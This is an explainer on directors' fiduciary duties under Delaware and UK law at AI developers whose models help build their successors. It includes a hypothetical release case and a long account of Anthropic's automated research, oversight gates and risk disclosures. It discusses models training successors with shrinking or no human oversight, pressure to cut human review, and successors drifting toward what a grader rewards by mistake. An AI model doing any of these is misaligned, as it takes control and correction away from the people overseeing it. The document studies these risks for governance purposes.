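# Fiduciary Duties of Directors at AI Companies Whose Products Depend on Self-Improving Systems

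## What do company directors owe, and to whom?

Directors are the members of a company's board, and their fiduciary duties legally require them to act for the benefit of the company and its stockholders rather than themselves. Directors of an artificial intelligence company owe the same duties as directors of a railway. AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic are unusual because they increasingly use their own models to build the next ones, which may make the business both more valuable and harder to control. Their directors may have to decide whether to release a model, delay it or stop work on its successor, and a stockholder who dislikes the result may sue them. No court has yet ruled on how the duties apply to such decisions, but the general rules are mostly settled, and arguments about AI boards start from them.

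Most of those rules come from Delaware. Section 101(a) of the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law* lets anyone form a corporation there, wherever they live. American courts generally apply the law of the state of incorporation to disputes between directors and stockholders, so a company with all its staff in San Francisco can have directors bound by Delaware law. OpenAI's operating company and Anthropic are both Delaware corporations, as are roughly two-thirds of the Fortune 500, according to the corporate lawyer Patrick Meson. In *The Duty of Care in American Corporate Law*, the law professor Melvin Eisenberg (2004) writes that Delaware also matters for a practical reason, which is that a specialist trial court, the Court of Chancery, hears almost all of the state's corporate cases, and a single judge decides each one without a jury.

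The UK frames the duty differently. Under section 172 of the Companies Act 2006, a director must act in the way they believe in good faith is most likely to promote the company's success for the benefit of its members (roughly, its shareholders) as a whole. In doing so, the director must consider matters such as long-term consequences, employees, customers and the community.

### The board and the managers

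Under section 141(a) of Delaware's corporation statute, the business of a company is "managed by or under the direction of" its board. A large company is nearly always managed under the board's direction. Officers such as the chief executive and finance chief run the business from day to day. The board hires them, sets their pay, approves the major plans and replaces them if it must. Eisenberg sorts directors' work into monitoring the business, following up on any worrying findings, and deciding the matters that come before the board.

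The board acts by vote, so a single director has no authority to halt a training run. The board can order the chief executive to halt the run, and it can dismiss a chief executive who refuses. Stockholders normally elect the directors and can usually remove them, but cannot give them orders. The Delaware Court of Chancery wrote in *In re Trados* (2013) that directors "need not cater to stockholder whim."

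Directors depend on information from other people, so section 141(e) of the Delaware Code fully protects a director who relies in good faith on reports from officers and employees, or from outside experts whom the company chose with reasonable care. An AI company's board will rely heavily on this protection because few directors could evaluate a frontier model themselves. The protection has limits, and the Delaware Supreme Court denied it to a board in Smith v. Van Gorkom (1985).

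### Care, loyalty and good faith

The duty of care requires directors to inform themselves and deliberate adequately before they decide. According to *The Delaware Way*, an official state guide to Delaware corporate law, they need only read the information material to the decision, but they must read it critically. Judges look at how much time the directors had, what they reviewed, how hard they questioned it and whether they took expert advice.

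The duty of loyalty requires directors to act in good faith for the corporation. They may not use their position for private gain, whether by steering a contract to a firm they own or by trading on confidential information. They also may not have the company break the law to increase its profits.

Both duties run to the corporation and its stockholders. A stranger whom the company's product injures may well have a claim under some other body of law, but directors do not owe that stranger a fiduciary duty. (A public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance stockholders' interests against those of others, complicates this.)

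Delaware courts treat good faith as part of the duty of loyalty, though lawyers once argued that it was a separate duty. *Delaware's Business Judgment Rule*, by the Delaware law firm Ross Aronstam & Moritz, quotes the prevailing rule that good faith does not stand on the same footing as care and loyalty. A director can therefore breach the duty of loyalty without profiting personally.

The leading definition of bad faith comes from a stockholder lawsuit over the severance package Disney paid its departing president, Michael Ovitz, which the law firm Morris James's *Disney Ruling Affirmed* (2006) puts at $130 million. The stockholders lost, but the Delaware Supreme Court used the case to distinguish three states of mind. A director who means to harm the company acts in bad faith, while gross negligence alone is not bad faith. Between the two, the court also counted it as bad faith when a director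 knows he has a duty and consciously disregards it, even if he has nothing to gain. The trial judge had earlier summed up that attitude as "we don't care about the risks."

The judges declined to make this a complete definition, and its limits are still changing. In an October 2026 post listed on CLS Blue Sky Blog's *duty of oversight* page, Robert Rhee counts four forms of bad faith, including failure in the duty to oversee the company. In November 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court agreed to hear an appeal on good faith in a case involving the internet company Cloudflare.

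### What directors should do and what a court will penalise

Asking whether a board "breached its duties" can mean asking whether it met the standard of conduct, which describes what directors should do, or the standard of review, which is the test a judge applies if someone sues. A good deal of the disagreement about AI boards comes from confusing the two. For most people the standards are the same. Eisenberg gives the example of a motorist, who should drive carefully and is judged in court on whether he did. For directors the standards differ, and the Court of Chancery wrote in *Trados* that the standard of review is always more forgiving.

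How strictly judges review a board's decision depends on the directors' interests and the kind of decision. If the directors are independent and disinterested, meaning they have no personal stake, judges apply the business judgment rule, which presumes that they acted on an informed basis and in good faith. A stockholder who sues has to rebut that presumption with evidence. In some recurring situations that tempt even honest directors, such as the sale of the company, judges apply a middle test called enhanced scrutiny. If conflicts leave the board without a disinterested and independent majority, judges apply the entire fairness test, and the directors generally have to show that the deal was fair.

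Under the business judgment rule, judges look mainly at how directors reached a decision, and ask only whether they were grossly negligent, meaning that they departed drastically from what a careful fiduciary would do. Judges examine the merits even less. According to Eisenberg, a decision need only be rational, not reasonable, and people seldom do anything that a judge would call irrational. As an example of an irrational decision, he cites a Pennsylvania case in which managers spent a company's money on a plant that they knew could not run at a profit, partly because it had no railway siding, and could not satisfactorily explain the spending. William Allen, a former head of the Court of Chancery, argued with two fellow judges that courts should drop even this rationality test where directors were informed, honest and disinterested. Eisenberg replies that an irrational decision itself suggests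 they were not.

Eisenberg gives an arithmetical reason for this leniency. Suppose a board can invest $1 million in either of two projects. The riskier one has a 75 percent chance of gaining $2 million and a 25 percent chance of losing the $1 million, for an expected gain of $1.25 million. The safer one has a 90 percent chance of gaining $1 million and otherwise breaks even, for an expected gain of $900,000. Stockholders, who can spread their money over many companies, should want the riskier project. Directors who would personally have to pay for a failure, and would collect none of the gain, would choose the safer one. In 2004 an outside director of a public company earned perhaps $50,000 a year in fees, while a bad decision could cost millions.

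He also worries about hindsight. In one experiment he describes, 112 anaesthesiologists judged the care in pairs of case files that differed only in whether the patient's injury was temporary or permanent. Their verdicts on identical care shifted by 30 percent when the injury was permanent. The subjects were doctors, but judges could easily show the same bias when reviewing the decisions of a board whose model has just caused a disaster.

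Not everyone accepts the distinction, which goes back to Eisenberg's *The Divergence of Standards of Conduct and Standards of Review* (1993). In *The Three Fiduciaries of Delaware Corporate Law* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2020), the law professor Lyman Johnson points out that directors lose the business judgment rule if they breach the duty of care, so the two standards require the same thing on care. He adds that a duty nobody can enforce may not be law at all. The first point seems right about process but wrong about results. A board that studies a question properly and then makes an unreasonable choice falls short of Eisenberg's standard of conduct but will still win in court. Johnson's second point is harder to dismiss, and it became more pressing after Delaware's legislature removed most of the monetary liability for breaching the duty of care.

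### The clause that removes damages

In September 1980 Jerome Van Gorkom, the chief executive of a railcar-leasing company named Trans Union, called a Saturday board meeting without telling most of the directors why. He spoke for twenty minutes about an offer to buy the company at $55 a share, when the stock was trading at about $38. The directors had no documents and no valuation of the company. They approved the sale after about two hours, and Van Gorkom signed the agreement that evening at a party for the opening of the Chicago opera season, though neither he nor any other director had read it.

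In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court held directors liable for gross negligence, although nobody had accused them of self-dealing or fraud. The high price offered for the company did not prove that they knew what it was worth. Section 141(e) did not protect them either, because it covers good-faith reliance on reports, not blind reliance, and an oral summary of a contract that the speaker had not read did not count as a report. According to the editor's note in Open Casebook's *The Duty of Care*, this is still the only case in which Delaware courts have made disinterested directors pay damages for lack of care.

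In 1986, after the price of directors' liability insurance soared, the Delaware legislature responded with section 102(b)(7). It allows a company's charter to free directors from paying damages for a breach of the duty of care, and such exculpation clauses are now standard. A clause cannot free directors from damages for disloyalty, acts not in good faith, knowing violations of law or transactions that brought them an improper personal benefit. Judges can still issue an injunction (National Law Review, *Amendment to Delaware General Corporation Law Section 102(b)(7)*). Since August 2022, a charter may also protect senior officers, but not against claims that belong to the corporation.

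That last exception matters because these cases usually reach a judge as derivative suits. When directors damage their company, the company is the injured party, but the directors decide whether it sues. A derivative suit lets a stockholder sue on the corporation's behalf, with any damages going to the corporation. Strict rules limit who may bring one.

### One release, three boards

Corvane, a hypothetical AI developer, has five directors and an exculpation clause in its charter. Its safety staff want six weeks to test whether a new model can help criminals break into computer networks. Management gives them eight days because a rival is about to launch. The board votes to release the model. A month later, criminals use it against Corvane's customers, the company pays $400 million to settle their claims, and a stockholder brings a derivative suit to make the directors repay the company.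 No court has decided such a case, so the analysis below applies settled rules to hypothetical facts.

Suppose first that the board was careless. The directors met by video for forty minutes, heard the chief executive say that testing had gone well, and never asked how long it had lasted or what it had found. All of them honestly thought the release was good for Corvane. This looks a lot like what the Trans Union board did in Van Gorkom, and a judge could well find gross negligence. The directors would still pay no damages, because the exculpation clause covers gross negligence. They might win even without the clause; the casebook editor doubts that a Delaware court would impose liability on the Van Gorkom facts today. But the chief executive, as an officer, has no exculpation in a derivative suit, so the stockholder could seek damages from her for a grossly careless review.

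Now suppose the board was conflicted. The directors spent two days on the test results and questioned the engineers closely, but the release was part of an exclusive contract with a distributor in which three of the five directors owned shares. Despite their diligence, the business judgment rule no longer protects them. Even with a conflicted majority, the board could have protected the contract under Section 144 by handing the decision to a committee of the two directors who had no stake, provided those two knew the material facts and acted in good faith and without gross negligence. An informed vote of the disinterested stockholders would also have protected it. Corvane's board did neither, so the three must show that the deal was fair to the company. If they fail, they face damages for disloyalty, and the clause does not protect them.

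Directors with a conflict of interest have a much harder case to defend, but they can still win. In *Trados*, the directors approved a $60 million merger that left the common stockholders with nothing, while investment funds with ties to several of the directors collected millions. The law firm Shearman & Sterling, in *In re Trados Directors Dodge a Bullet* (2013), described a judge who found the board's process extremely deficient and then, perhaps reluctantly, ruled for the defendants.

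Finally, suppose the board was knowingly indifferent. No director stood to gain. The head of safety wrote to all five that the tests were unfinished, that the early results were alarming and that company policy required the board to review them before any release. The directors understood that this review was their job. They agreed by email not to open the results, because they meant to launch regardless, and then voted to launch. This closely fits the *Disney* court's description of bad faith, because the directors knew of a duty and consciously disregarded it. The exculpation clause does not apply, and Delaware law does not let the company reimburse them for the damages either. Of the three boards, this one is the most likely to pay damages, although its members took no money and may have spent at least as much time on the matter as the careless directors did.

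The stockholder would have to prove that state of mind, and few boards leave emails like these. A small change in the facts would also reverse the result. If the directors had opened the results, argued about them and concluded in good faith that a prompt launch with some extra safeguards was still best for Corvane, they would have made a business judgment. Even if it was a terrible one, a Delaware judge would almost certainly have deferred to it unless the release itself was illegal.

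## How far do frontier AI companies depend on systems that build their successors?

Corvane's directors voted on whether to release a new model to customers. At a real frontier developer, a company that builds the most capable AI models, that model may already have spent weeks inside the company helping to build its replacement. Anthropic, which makes Claude, has told investors that using models this way speeds up its research and strengthens its lead over rivals. A board that slows the process for safety's sake is interfering with something the business plan relies on.

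### The loop, step by step

To build a model, a company writes the training software, gathers data, and runs many small experiments to find out which changes are worth making. It then does the main training run, which can last months, and tests the model. A few years ago, people did nearly all of this by hand.

AI models now take part in every stage of building their successors. Rai reported in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* that Anthropic uses Claude to write and review code, run experiments, produce and process training data, and automate evaluations and safety audits. Some of this work shapes the next model directly, as when a model writes the training examples its successor learns from. A model may also grade the successor's answers during training, and the successor then drifts towards whatever the grader rewards, including answers it rewards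 by mistake. The self-improvement loop closes when the finished successor takes over the same jobs and does more of them.

Building a successor differs from the self-correction that many AI products already perform. A coding assistant that checks its answer and tries again changes its behavior in that session but not its training procedure.

AI companies can automate the development of new models to different degrees. In AI-assisted research, people decide what to try and use models to do it faster. In mostly automated research, models also design the experiments, while people choose the goals and judge the results. Under full recursive self-improvement (RSI), a system designs and trains its successor with few or no human decisions at each step. A company can be at different points on this scale for different tasks, as Anthropic is, for example.

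### What Anthropic has measured

Most of the public evidence concerns Anthropic, because it has published data about its own staff and let outsiders examine its records. *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay by Anthropic's Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, reports that as of May Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code merged into the company's codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. According to Rai, Claude wrote more than 90 percent of code contributions in September, and the volume per engineer from July to September averaged more than 45 times the 2024 level.

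Nobody thinks that Anthropic's research goes 45 times faster. Models may write long-winded code, and coding is only part of a researcher's job. The nonprofit evaluator METR (2026) tried to work out what the earlier, eightfold figure implied. One of its methods was the Cobb-Douglas formula from economics, which here says that

research output = (code output)^β × (other work)^(1−β),

where β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. If β is one half and code output rises eightfold while the other work stays the same, research output rises by the square root of eight, or about 2.8 times. All of METR's models put the gain from coding agents above a doubling. They assume, though, that a line of code is as useful and as concise as it was before 2025, which is the very thing in doubt.

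Staff estimates are higher. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 employees across its research teams, and the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with the company's best model as with no AI. Favaro and Clark think the true figure was somewhat lower. In a review of an earlier Anthropic report, METR (2026) had already criticized the company's reliance on a staff survey, citing the small sample, the framing of the questions and people's difficulty judging their own productivity.

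Controlled tests avoid that problem but cover narrower work. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up code that trains a small AI model. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up, and by April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up. The size of the gain depends on how slow the starting code is, so the comparison with people and older models is more informative than the multiple itself.

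In another test, closer to real research, Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents the open AI safety problem of whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. A score of zero meant the strong model did no better than its supervisor, and 100 percent meant it did as well as if it had trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23 percent in a week. The agents reached 97 percent over 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed every experiment, but people had picked the problem and written the scoring rules. Their method also did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

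People still have the advantage in choosing which problem to work on. Favaro and Clark took 129 moments when an Anthropic researcher had taken a wrong turn and had various models suggest the next step. Another Claude model, which was shown how the session ended, rated the AI's suggestion better than the researcher's choice 51 percent of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64 percent for Mythos Preview. On 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the AI's suggestion was rated better only about 20 percent of the time. The models' suggestions are improving, but Anthropic chose the first set of moments because the researcher had done badly.

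Claude writes code faster than people can read it, and human review has become a bottleneck. If review takes a fifth of a project's time and never gets faster, the project can never go more than five times faster, however good the models become. This creates commercial pressure to speed up or reduce human review. Anthropic already has a Claude reviewer read every proposed change, and calculated that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. That makes the reviewer useful as an extra check, but replacing people with it would be rather alarming.

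### An outside estimate

The best estimate of the overall effect comes from METR, which analysed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff from mid-August to late October 2026. The Indian Express reported in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* that METR tracked an index of test scores for Anthropic's models, including three it had not released. Since October 2025 the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Staff who used the best internal model now put their own productivity gain at about 12-fold, another sign that such estimates can differ widely from measured progress.

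METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training as the cause of the speed-up. Its best guess was that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the speed-up, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. Outsiders cannot properly check that estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most convincing. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster, as Boston 25 News reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. The estimate also covers only well-specified tasks, which are the easiest to measure.

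Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for handling dangerous capabilities, sets a doubling in the pace of progress as a threshold. Zinner explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) that one way to meet it is to observe or expect two years' worth of progress in one, provided that automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling and the trend looks likely to bring still greater acceleration. In August Anthropic put the acceleration at less than twofold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR calculated that figures in the unredacted report implied a factor of 1.97.

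On 10 November Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. A day earlier it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold by itself, though it called that assessment uncertain.

### Is this recursive self-improvement?

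The answer depends largely on how "self-improving" is defined. *The Ungovernable Machine*, a Stanford Law School post about the duties of boards, uses the term for systems that make lasting changes to the mechanisms that produce their intelligence, get better at making these changes with each round, and do so under only limited human control.

Anthropic's practice largely meets the condition of lasting change. Claude writes code for the systems that train later versions of Claude, and the changes carry over. Whether Claude is modifying itself or a successor makes little difference to a board, which has to deal with the result either way.

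Whether the gains compound is less certain. METR's data fit a line that became about twice as steep in late 2025, which means progress sped up, but compounding would make the line keep getting steeper. METR did find that AI's contribution was growing, and Anthropic expects further acceleration, so the gains may already be compounding to some extent.

People still have substantial control over AI development, since they choose the research directions, review the work and decide what to train, but their share of the process is shrinking quickly. Michael Sellitto, Anthropic's head of policy for the Asia-Pacific region, said on 3 December that Claude led about zero percent of the process of building a new model at the start of 2026, 3 percent by March and 26 percent by August. He added that without intervention, models might train the next generation with no human oversight as early as 2027,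 which he called "extremely dangerous" (Rediff, *Why Anthropic Wants A 'Speed Limit' On AI's Self-Improvement*, 2026). Deciding what counts as "leading" part of the process is a matter of judgement, so the upward trend is more reliable than the exact percentages.

Anthropic is thus somewhere between AI-assisted and mostly automated research, and moving towards the latter. Other forecasts put the next step a little later than Sellitto's does. Clark, another Anthropic co-founder, told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that the chance of a model fully training its successor by the end of 2028 was better than 60 percent. OpenAI aims to have an AI researcher that can advance both deep learning and alignment (the work of making models behave as intended) by March 2028, and reports strong progress. That would be a large step towards automation, but such a researcher could still work under human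 direction.

All these forecasts come from companies with a stake in being believed. Progress could also stall, though Favaro and Clark think this unlikely. They accept that research judgement may not improve with more computing power and data, and that chips and electricity may run short.

### What investors have been told

Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October. This is its prospectus, which describes the company and its risks to potential shareholders. The cover describes a public benefit corporation whose purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Later, the document links the company's commercial future to recursive self-improvement. Zvi Mowshowitz, who read it closely for his newsletter thezvi, concluded that "closing the loop" in this way is the core business plan,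 and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals otherwise.

Anthropic told investors that its success depends in large part on continuing to develop the most advanced models, as Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* notes, and that new models drive customer demand. Claude helps build those models sooner. In its amended filing of 2 November, the company wrote that the computing power it devotes to its own use of Claude compounds these gains and is "continuously accelerating our pace of development". On this account, a rival whose models sped up its development more would gradually pull ahead.

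A company's spending is better evidence of its dependence on these systems than its own descriptions, because a company selling shares has a strong incentive to exaggerate its technological advantage. Since April 2026, Anthropic's internal use of Claude, valued at the prices customers pay, has exceeded its payroll each month, excluding stock awards. List prices overstate what the computing costs Anthropic, but the company could have sold at least some of that capacity to customers and chose to use it internally.

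Anthropic also warned that using AI in its own research could carry progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models", according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. It also warned that it might lose sight of processes that no group of people could then understand or control. In October it wrote that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards, and a week later it added that this had already happened.

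Companies fill risk sections with warnings because they fear lawsuits over what they leave out, and many of those warnings never come true, unlike admissions about what has already happened. The November amendment also contained something close to a limit. Infobae's *Claude ya escribe el 90% del código de Anthropic* (2026) quotes the company as saying it does not expect to be able to use Claude safely to build successive frontier models on its own, without meaningful human supervision or understanding, even if that becomes technically possible. Anthropic is considering policy changes to keep people in charge. It has therefore told investors both that its business needs the loop and that it does not expect to be able to run it safely without people.

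### Why slowing down is expensive

Anthropic's 2 November filing lists $895.4 billion in spending commitments, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, which both the loop and Anthropic's customers use. The National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* notes that this total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion that the company may have to pay under arrangements without fixed amounts. By 10 November the total had reached $900.9 billion, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Of this, $70.7 billion is due in the year to September 2027, and payments on much of the rest extend as far as 2045.

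Many of these costs are fixed. Anthropic owes $111 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $31 billion to Microsoft under cloud contracts that bind it "regardless of actual usage". Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion. At that rate, it would take in about $68 billion a year, less than the $70.7 billion due on the commitments alone. Anthropic therefore has to increase its revenue to meet its bills, and it depends on new models to do so.

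Pausing the loop would not waste all the money Anthropic has committed, because computers that stop training models can serve customers instead, and existing models would still bring in revenue. At the average rate for the coming year, about $2.7 billion of commitments falls due in any 14 days and about $17 billion in any 90, but Anthropic would owe this money with or without a pause. The cost of waiting is the revenue a better model would have brought in, plus any customers who leave for a rival in the meantime. This cost is hard to estimate and could be small for a short delay and very large for a long one.

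Anthropic could survive a short delay. It held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, and it estimated in November that its share offering and a related private sale would raise another $84.6 billion. But its growth has slowed. Hindustan Times reported in *Don't expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon* that revenue rose about 45 percent in the third quarter, a third of the previous quarter's rate, and the company returned to an operating loss. Directors can more easily be cautious while money is coming in quickly than after investors have started to worry.

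### The decisions that reach the board

Managers can decide how much to automate through a series of steps that each seem too small to bring to the board. A team might let Claude merge minor fixes without human review, then larger ones, then changes to the training software. The company could move from AI-assisted to mostly automated research without anyone ever voting on it. A board that wants a say has to ask for one in advance, for instance by requiring its approval before AI leads more than a certain share of model-building. At Anthropic that share rose from 3 to 26 percent in about five months, a period in which a board might meet only once or twice.

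Directors also have to decide which human approval gates to keep, meaning the points where work stops until a person approves the next step. Obvious places for a gate are before a model's code enters the training software, before anyone changes how the company tests its models, and before a large training run begins. The point when staff start using a new model for research is easier to overlook because customers don't see it, but it starts the next round of self-improvement. A waiting period there counts as a gate only if a person must give approval when it ends. Anthropic has committed to a 14-day wait at that point, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed 60 to 90 days for the industry in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

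The Stanford post adds two technical controls, a sandbox that limits what a system can change and a log that nobody can alter. Both cost money and can slow the work, so companies are tempted to do without them. An approval gate can also become a formality if the person in charge of it has too many changes to review properly.

The hardest decision is when to stop. Test scores lag behind the research that produced them, so a board that waits for proof of dangerous acceleration may get it one or two models late. Anthropic tries to avoid this by letting expectations count towards its threshold. But its plans for responding once the threshold is crossed, as Zinner describes them, centre on closer monitoring, stronger security and more testing. Crossing the threshold does not require the directors to halt anything, so they would have to decide for themselves whether to stop.

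Directors make part of any decision to stop training years earlier, when they approve contracts for computing power. Anthropic's agreement with Amazon runs to 2036 whether or not the company needs the machines. Its agreement with SpaceX costs about $3.1 billion a month, but Anthropic can leave on 90 days' notice from early 2027. Such short-term capacity lowers profit margins, but a board that thinks it may one day have to stop training could reasonably pay extra for the right to cancel.

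## Must directors put stockholders first when safety costs money?

The directors of an ordinary Delaware corporation may pay extra for the right to stop training, at their stockholders' expense, if they honestly believe that this caution will benefit the company in the long run, but they may not do it purely for the sake of the public. Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, are ordinary corporations. Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations (PBCs), whose directors may consider harm to outsiders whether or not preventing it benefits the company.

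### Henry Ford's cheaper cars

In the summer of 1916, the Ford Motor Company had nearly $54 million in cash and bonds and could expect to earn more than $60 million in the next year. Henry Ford, who dominated the board, decided to pay no more special dividends for the time being. He planned to put the profits into a bigger plant and an iron smelter, and to cut the price of a car from $440 to $360, which meant giving up at least $48 million a year. He said he wanted to employ more men and help them build up their lives and homes. The Dodge brothers, who owned a minority of the shares, sued.

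In *Dodge v. Ford Motor Co* (1919), the Michigan Supreme Court held, in an opinion by Justice Ostrander, that a business corporation exists "primarily for the profit of the stockholders." Directors may choose how to pursue that profit but may not replace it with another goal. They could build a hospital for the company's workers, because that would be incidental to the business, but they could not adopt a general plan to benefit mankind at the stockholders' expense. The court upheld an order to pay a large special dividend.

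However, the same court let Ford build his smelter and expand his plant. "The judges are not business experts," Ostrander wrote, adding that companies must often plan for a distant future. The court also did not reverse the price cut. Ford lost only on cash that the company did not need, since his whole building plan would have cost about $24 million and left the company with nearly $30 million. A safety program is more like the smelter than the idle cash, because it is part of running the business. The most famous case on stockholder primacy (the rule that directors must ultimately serve stockholders) therefore did little to restrict operating decisions, even though the judges had no doubt that philanthropy had influenced Ford's.

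Lawyers disagree about how much weight *Dodge* deserves. Rhee (2023) calls its sentence about profit gratuitous, and the court could probably have ordered the dividend without it, since earlier cases already let judges intervene when directors withheld profits in bad faith. *Dodge* is also a Michigan decision, so it does not bind Delaware's judges. But Delaware Vice Chancellor Travis Laster treats it as a landmark in *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (2024), and Delaware's own cases have arrived at the same rule.

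### Craigslist and Revlon

Craigslist, the classified-ads website, lets people post most ads for free. In 2008 its two controlling stockholders, Craig Newmark and Jim Buckmaster, were also directors, and they wanted the site to keep its public-service character even after their deaths. They worried about eBay, which owned 28.4 percent of the company and had begun to compete with it, so they adopted a "poison pill", a plan that dilutes the shares of anyone who acquires too large a stake. In practice, the plan prevented eBay from selling its whole holding to one buyer.

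In *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), the Delaware Court of Chancery struck down craigslist's poison pill. The judge admired Craig Newmark and Jim Buckmaster's wish to serve communities, but noted that they had chosen a for-profit company and accepted millions of dollars from eBay. He could not approve a policy that, by the defendants' own admission, was not meant to make a for-profit company as valuable as possible for its stockholders.

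A board that wants to spend money on safety is in a much better position than Newmark and Buckmaster were. They had used a takeover defense, so the judge applied enhanced scrutiny and they had to justify it. For ordinary business decisions, he wrote, the court will not question a rational judgment that higher wages, charitable gifts or a particular corporate culture will eventually benefit stockholders. Newmark and Buckmaster had also barely tried to show such a benefit. The judge supplied part of the argument himself, noting that free ads attracted the huge audience that New York property brokers and some employers paid to reach. He also found that their real motive was to punish eBay for competing.

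Directors lose much of this freedom when they decide to sell the company for cash. In the Delaware Supreme Court's *Revlon, Inc. v. MacAndrews & Forbes Holdings* (1986), the cosmetics company Revlon had tried to fend off a takeover by Pantry Pride by buying back ten million of its own shares in exchange for notes, a kind of debt. The notes later lost value. Pantry Pride bid $56.25 a share and announced that it would top any offer from the investment firm Forstmann Little. The board still agreed to sell Revlon to Forstmann for $57.25 a share, partly because Forstmann promised to support the price of the notes.

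The court ruled that the directors had breached their duty of loyalty. Once they had decided on a cash sale, they had to get the best price. They could consider other groups only if doing so brought stockholders some "rationally related" benefit, and stockholders who are about to be bought out gain nothing from the company's good relations with its lenders.

The same reasoning would apply to an AI developer that was an ordinary corporation. Suppose two companies bid for it in cash, and the higher bidder plans to disband the safety team. The directors could not accept the lower bid merely because the public would be safer. After the sale, the stockholders would own no part of the company and so could not benefit from its caution.

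### How an ordinary board can pay for safety

Miller (2023) believes the Delaware Supreme Court settled long ago that directors must always manage the company for its stockholders, and he finds it shocking that eminent law professors still write otherwise. Laster likewise holds that directors must seek to maximize the company's long-term value for its stockholders, and may look after employees, customers or the public only as a means to that end.

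Directors still have a lot of discretion when their goal is long-term value. Laster reasons that directors should plan far ahead because stockholders' investment in a company is, in principle, permanent and the company itself may last forever. A fund cannot insist that directors launch a model before the end of the quarter. In one case Laster describes, the directors of Airgas kept up their takeover defenses although short-term traders wanted to sell at the price offered. The directors believed the company was worth more, and the court let them keep the defenses. An AI board can similarly accept a bad year to reduce the chance of an accident that would destroy the company.

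Such a board can easily find a commercial reason for safety. A serious accident could bring lawsuits, drive away customers and staff, and prompt stricter regulation. Laster himself writes that a company whose harmful conduct makes it a pariah cannot create durable value, and that directors "can and should" consider this. Under the business judgment rule, a judge would ask only whether the link between safety and long-term value was rational. If a stockholder sued disinterested directors for spending billions on testing and security, the directors would very probably win.

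Directors who defend a safety delay as good for stockholders in the long run must believe that it is. If the minutes record that the board expected a delay to hurt stockholders even in the long run and chose it anyway for the sake of humanity, the directors have admitted to pursuing the wrong goal, which could be worse for them than carelessness. Meta's directors argued in McRitchie that the exculpation clause in the company's charter protected them. Laster replied that it would not have if the plaintiff had been right about the law, because directors who knowingly pursue the wrong objective have conceivably acted in bad faith. He was discussing directors accused of caring too much about their own company's value, but his reasoning seems to apply equally to directors who care too little about it.

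This gives lawyers a good reason to have the board record a commercial justification for every safety measure. But the record may not protect directors who don't believe the justification. The judge in the craigslist case called the company's supposed culture a fiction that the defendants had invoked for the trial.

### Whether harm to the rest of the economy counts

Large investors usually own shares in more than one company. In June 2023, institutions held 75 percent of Meta's publicly traded shares, and the law requires many of them to diversify. If a company makes an extra $1 billion in a way that costs other companies $2 billion, an investor who owns shares across the whole market ends up poorer, even though the first company's share price has gone up. Economists call such a cost to others an externality.

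James McRitchie, a Meta stockholder, argued that directors should serve their stockholders as diversified investors, whose returns depend on the whole economy. He alleged that Meta had put user engagement ahead of teenagers' mental health and had spread misinformation because misinformation kept people on the site. The board pointed to $5 billion of spending on safety, and McRitchie replied that Meta had spent $44 billion buying back its own shares in 2021 alone. Laster had to assume at that stage that the factual allegations were true, but he dismissed the case because a company's directors owe duties to its stockholders only as owners of its shares.

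No Delaware court had stated this rule outright before, so Laster inferred it from how courts had decided other cases. When one company buys another, judges care a great deal about whether the seller's stockholders got a good price. That would make little sense if directors served diversified investors, who often own shares in both companies and so both pay and receive the price. Judges also usually regard a director's large shareholding as a reason to trust the director, but it would be a conflict of interest under McRitchie's theory.

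Laster called externalities a serious concern but thought corporate law a poor way to deal with them. Delaware has only about a million people, and a company that disliked strict rules there could incorporate in another state. He also cited the law professors Marcel Kahan and Edward Rock, who warn that investors with shares in every competitor might want those competitors to produce less and charge more. An investor who owned part of every leading AI developer might similarly want them all to slow down, either to avoid a disaster or to end an expensive race. Directors with a duty to such investors would have to please them whichever their reason.

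The ruling is clearer about what directors must do than about what they may do. *Compulsion No, Opportunity Yes in the Delaware Law of Externalities* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2024) calls the result unsurprising but raises the concern that the opinion's broad wording casts doubt on a board's freedom to take diversified investors into account. Laster's opinion lets directors consider those investors when they think doing so will also help their own company. A board that knowingly sacrificed its own company's value to benefit its investors' other holdings would be taking a much bigger legal risk.

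### Would a $75 billion delay be worth it?

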